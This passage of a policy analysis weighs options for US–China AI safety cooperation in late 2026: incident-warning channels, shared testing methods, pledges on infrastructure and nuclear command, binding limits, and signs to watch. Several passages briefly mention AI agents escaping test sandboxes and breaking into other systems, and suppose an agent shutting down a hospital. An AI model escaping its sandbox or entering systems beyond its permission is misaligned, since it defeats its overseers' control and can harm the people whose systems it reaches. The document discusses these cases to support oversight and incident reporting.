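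The infrastructure pledge would be difficult to write. If it covered only attacks that used AI, a government could black out a city with commands typed by hand without breaking it. If it covered all cyberattacks on infrastructure, it would mostly repeat the 2015 UN norm. Banning hidden access to infrastructure as well would add more, but neither government admits to seeking such access. Armed forces would probably insist on an exception for war, when they might want to disable a port or a power station that supplied a naval base.

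A pledge to leave nuclear command networks alone seems more promising, since it would protect a small number of systems that both governments badly want to keep working. But it would restrict intelligence services, which may enter such networks to look for signs of an attack. It could also restrict American commanders in a war over Taiwan. Some analysts think China uses some of the same command systems for nuclear and conventional missiles, so commanders might want to disrupt those systems without intending to threaten China's nuclear weapons.

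Shared testing methods could help someone misuse a model, but the two sides could reduce that risk by starting with sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which developers test AI agents. Reddy blames poorly designed test environments for the recent escapes and suggests that common methods could cover sandbox testing. An engineer who explained how an agent escaped would help others build better sandboxes without sharing the agent's hacking techniques.

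### The broad design: binding limits

Advocates of binding limits disagree about what to limit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to use the September talks to bring up slowing the development of the most advanced AI models when safety work falls behind. Representative Yassamin Ansari's proposed ban would go further, but only through American law.

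A binding agreement could address a problem that neither country can easily solve alone. Reddy explains that a company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a competitor, and that countries similarly fear losing ground to each other. If both governments imposed the same delay, neither would lose as much ground by being careful. The Center for American Progress argues that such an arrangement would need mutual self-interest rather than trust.

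The Center also worries that important groups may not work seriously on pacing until at least one of the governments treats it as a possibility. Officials could wait for a proven method while researchers waited for officials to show interest. Talks could break that deadlock even if they produced no agreement for years.

However, neither president wants such limits. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Prescott, 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). After meeting Xi that week, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Bresnick writes that Beijing suspects American safety rhetoric is meant to lock China into second place. A limit on training larger models would give that suspicion some basis, because it would come while American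 companies were ahead.

Inspection is another obstacle, and it would be hard to overcome even if both leaders changed their minds. The most achievable binding limit is probably a signed version of the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments have already endorsed and neither has much reason to violate. This small step would satisfy few advocates of the broad design, but it would show that the two countries can sign an agreement on AI.

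### Rules that each country makes for itself

Some useful measures do not require a negotiated agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety at home. He describes the approach as modest and pragmatic. Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but writes that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

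Reddy suggests rules on who may use the most capable hacking models. Developers would have to check customers' identities and monitor their use, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in some of their cybersecurity programmes. Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to advanced models. But identity checks and monitoring do not work on the open models that many Chinese developers publish.

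Domestic rules can survive a diplomatic quarrel. If Beijing suspended the dialogue over Taiwan, an American law requiring companies to report escaped AI agents would stay in force. But either government could quietly stop enforcing its rules, and the other would have no agreed way to complain. Domestic rules and a channel between the two governments would therefore work better together.

### What the governments have settled

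The table lists what negotiators would need to settle for each design. Each broader design also needs most of what the narrower ones do.

| Requirement | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Settled by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which incidents call for a warning | Which targets are off limits, and whether hidden access counts | Which weapons or models the limits cover | Only in general terms, as "AI incidents" and "risks and benefits" |
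| Named offices | A duty desk in each capital | A testing body in each country | Inspectors and a body to hear complaints | No; only the two leaders of the dialogue are public |
| Legal basis | A memorandum would be enough | A joint statement or memorandum | A treaty or executive agreement, with domestic laws | No; each government issued its own announcement |
| Place for the armed forces | A tested way to pass warnings to commanders | Officers help to write the pledges | Defence ministries join the negotiations | No; military talks are separate |
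| Meeting schedule | Technical talks several times a year | Added sessions on testing | Regular reviews of compliance | No; they announced only one further round, for November |
| Open during disputes | A promise to answer messages | The same promise, and a rule that the pledges continue | Limits on when either side may withdraw | No |

The governments have gone further on trade than on AI. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent listed the trade and investment councils and a framework for reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion among the year's results, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) on 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. He said only that he hoped to achieve the warning channel and the exchange of testing methods.

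Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a *Politico* report that the AI channel may amount to Bessent and He Lifeng phoning each other in a crisis. A call would at least reach powerful people quickly. But neither man could read an AI agent's logs, and the arrangement would end when either left his job.

The military side may join another way. Global Times reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Its account does not mention AI as part of the plan, but the presidents could use the plan to connect the AI channel to the armed forces without adding generals to the trade talks.

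A rule about disputes could be short. For example:

> Each government will acknowledge a message within one hour, at any time. Neither will refuse a message or close the channel because of a dispute about another subject. Acknowledging a message does not mean accepting the sender's account.

The final sentence would let a Chinese duty officer reply without appearing to excuse an American provocation. Neither government could enforce the rule, but ignoring a message would break a specific promise, which might discourage silence a little.

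### What the experts expect

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicates cooperation. In the council's *Media Briefing* (2026), his colleague Rush Doshi called the AI dialogue "thinner than expected."

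Others are more hopeful. Before the May summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called 2026 a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024. Wang Huiyao, founder of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, urges the two countries to manage AI's risks together. Kyle Chan said in an AFP report in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan still thinks an arms control treaty is very unlikely.

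These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful ones are mostly about talks and the gloomy ones are about limits. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, but named mistrust as an obstacle. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

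A harder argument against the talks is that they help China gain time. Doshi said that Xi wanted to lock in stable relations for the rest of Trump's term and use the time better than the United States did. He was describing the whole relationship and did not call for an end to the AI dialogue. An American opponent of the talks could still argue that friendly talks make Washington slower to restrict chips or punish hacking. The evidence for this is weak so far, since Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

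Chinese opponents could similarly argue that, if American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, each technical exchange gives Washington a better idea of what Chinese laboratories can do and which ones to sanction. This objection would be strongest against shared tests and weakest against a warning that contains only addresses and account names.

The narrow design will probably exist in some form by the end of 2028, because both governments have promised it and it requires little of them. The middle design is less likely to be adopted in full, although the governments could exchange some testing methods or make a pledge on nuclear command. A broad agreement is very unlikely by then unless a shock changes both leaders' views.

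Even if the governments build the narrow design, it may not last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 70 per cent chance that they set up a working channel, a 60 per cent chance that it then survives its first serious dispute, and a 60 per cent chance that the next American president keeps it. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The calculation leaves out the fact that a channel that had proved its worth in a crisis would probably be harder to abandon.

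### What could decide the outcome

Most of the important dates in the next two years are already known.

| Date | Event | Possible effect on the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires | Bessent and He could stop meeting |
| January 2027 | A new US Congress takes office | New reporting rules, or new barriers to cooperation |
| Autumn 2027 | The Communist Party is due to hold its congress | He Lifeng, who will be 72, could leave the leadership |
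| January 2028 | Taiwan is due to elect a president | Beijing could suspend contacts in protest |
| November 2028 | The United States elects a president | Trump cannot run again |

A serious crisis over Taiwan is the most obvious threat to a lasting framework. In 2022 China suspended the military maritime talks for 20 months, going by the dates in UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. If it suspended the AI dialogue for as long in May 2028, when Taiwan's next president takes office, the talks would not restart until January 2030. By then the next American president would have been in office for a year, and many of the American officials who set up the talks would probably have left.

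Technical staff might be able to keep exchanging notices if the ministers stopped meeting, but only if Beijing treated the two activities separately. Negotiators could make that separation easier by setting out the notice channel in its own text, without naming the ministers.

**A serious AI accident** could help or hurt, depending on how the governments behaved in the first few days. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital and Beijing warned Washington before reporters found out, supporters could cite the warning to defend the channel. The same accident could end the channel if Beijing hid what it knew. An accident in a third country might be the easiest to learn from, because neither rival would be the victim.

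A scare does not guarantee lasting action. Prescott points out that in the summer of 2026, Trump's officials strictly limited the release of Anthropic's Fable model but soon lifted the limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right, but a catastrophe could also frighten both governments and make them less willing to talk.

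Congress could help by requiring AI companies to report serious incidents and by funding permanent staff. But it has blocked technical cooperation with China before. Since 2011, a provision in NASA's budget has largely barred the agency from working directly with China unless it gets special permission. A similar provision in another budget could stop American officials from exchanging test methods with their Chinese counterparts, even if the president approved.

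Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the US–China relationship had "stabilized at the top without stabilizing underneath", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026). He thinks Trump values his friendship with Xi for its own sake, while Xi uses it to influence American decisions. If he is right, the arrangement may be fairly safe while Trump is in office but much less safe afterwards.

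Treasury Secretary Bessent's position also matters because he leads the administration's work on overall relations with China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November he blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company linked to the Nvidia scandal. His public dispute with the department that enforces chip controls may make it harder for him to make promises to Beijing about technology.

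The next American president may inherit a dialogue associated with Trump and described in his terms. A Democrat could want to distance herself from both, and a Republican who had campaigned against China might prefer to start again. A weekly channel run by civil servants would be more likely to survive than an arrangement between Bessent and He, because ending the channel would require a decision, while the arrangement would lapse unless somebody acted to keep it.

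### Signs to watch for

The American companies face the earliest deadlines. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team by 31 December 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which cites Reuters. By 31 January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum standards for internal controls and to have convened an independent board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. If the controls work, the companies should notice escaped agents sooner and Washington should have more to report.

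An outsider can check the other signs in government announcements, company disclosures and the news.

| What to look for | Encouraging | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements after the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December | Both governments give a date for the next AI round | They praise the dialogue without giving a date |
| The AI talks after the trade truce expires | They go ahead even if the trade talks stall | The governments postpone both together |
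| Lists of participants | They include AI testing bodies and defence officials | They contain only trade and finance officials, or remain secret |
| The definition of an incident | The same text appears on both governments' websites | Each government publishes its own version |
| The strategic stability action plan | It connects the AI channel to military contacts | It leaves AI out |
| A company's AI agent breaking into a system in the other country | Both governments confirm that they exchanged information | One government learns about it from reporters |
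| A new dispute over Taiwan | Technical staff keep meeting | China suspends the AI talks with the military ones |
| The first half of 2029 | The new administration names someone to lead the talks | The post stays empty |

Some of these signs should be easier to interpret in 2027. China hosted the Asia-Pacific summit in 2026 and the United States is hosting the Group of 20, which gave Trump and Xi each a reason to visit the other's country. Vietnam and Britain are due to host those summits in 2027. If AI delegations meet that year in a month when the presidents have no plans to see each other, that will be better evidence of a lasting arrangement than another announcement in Miami.
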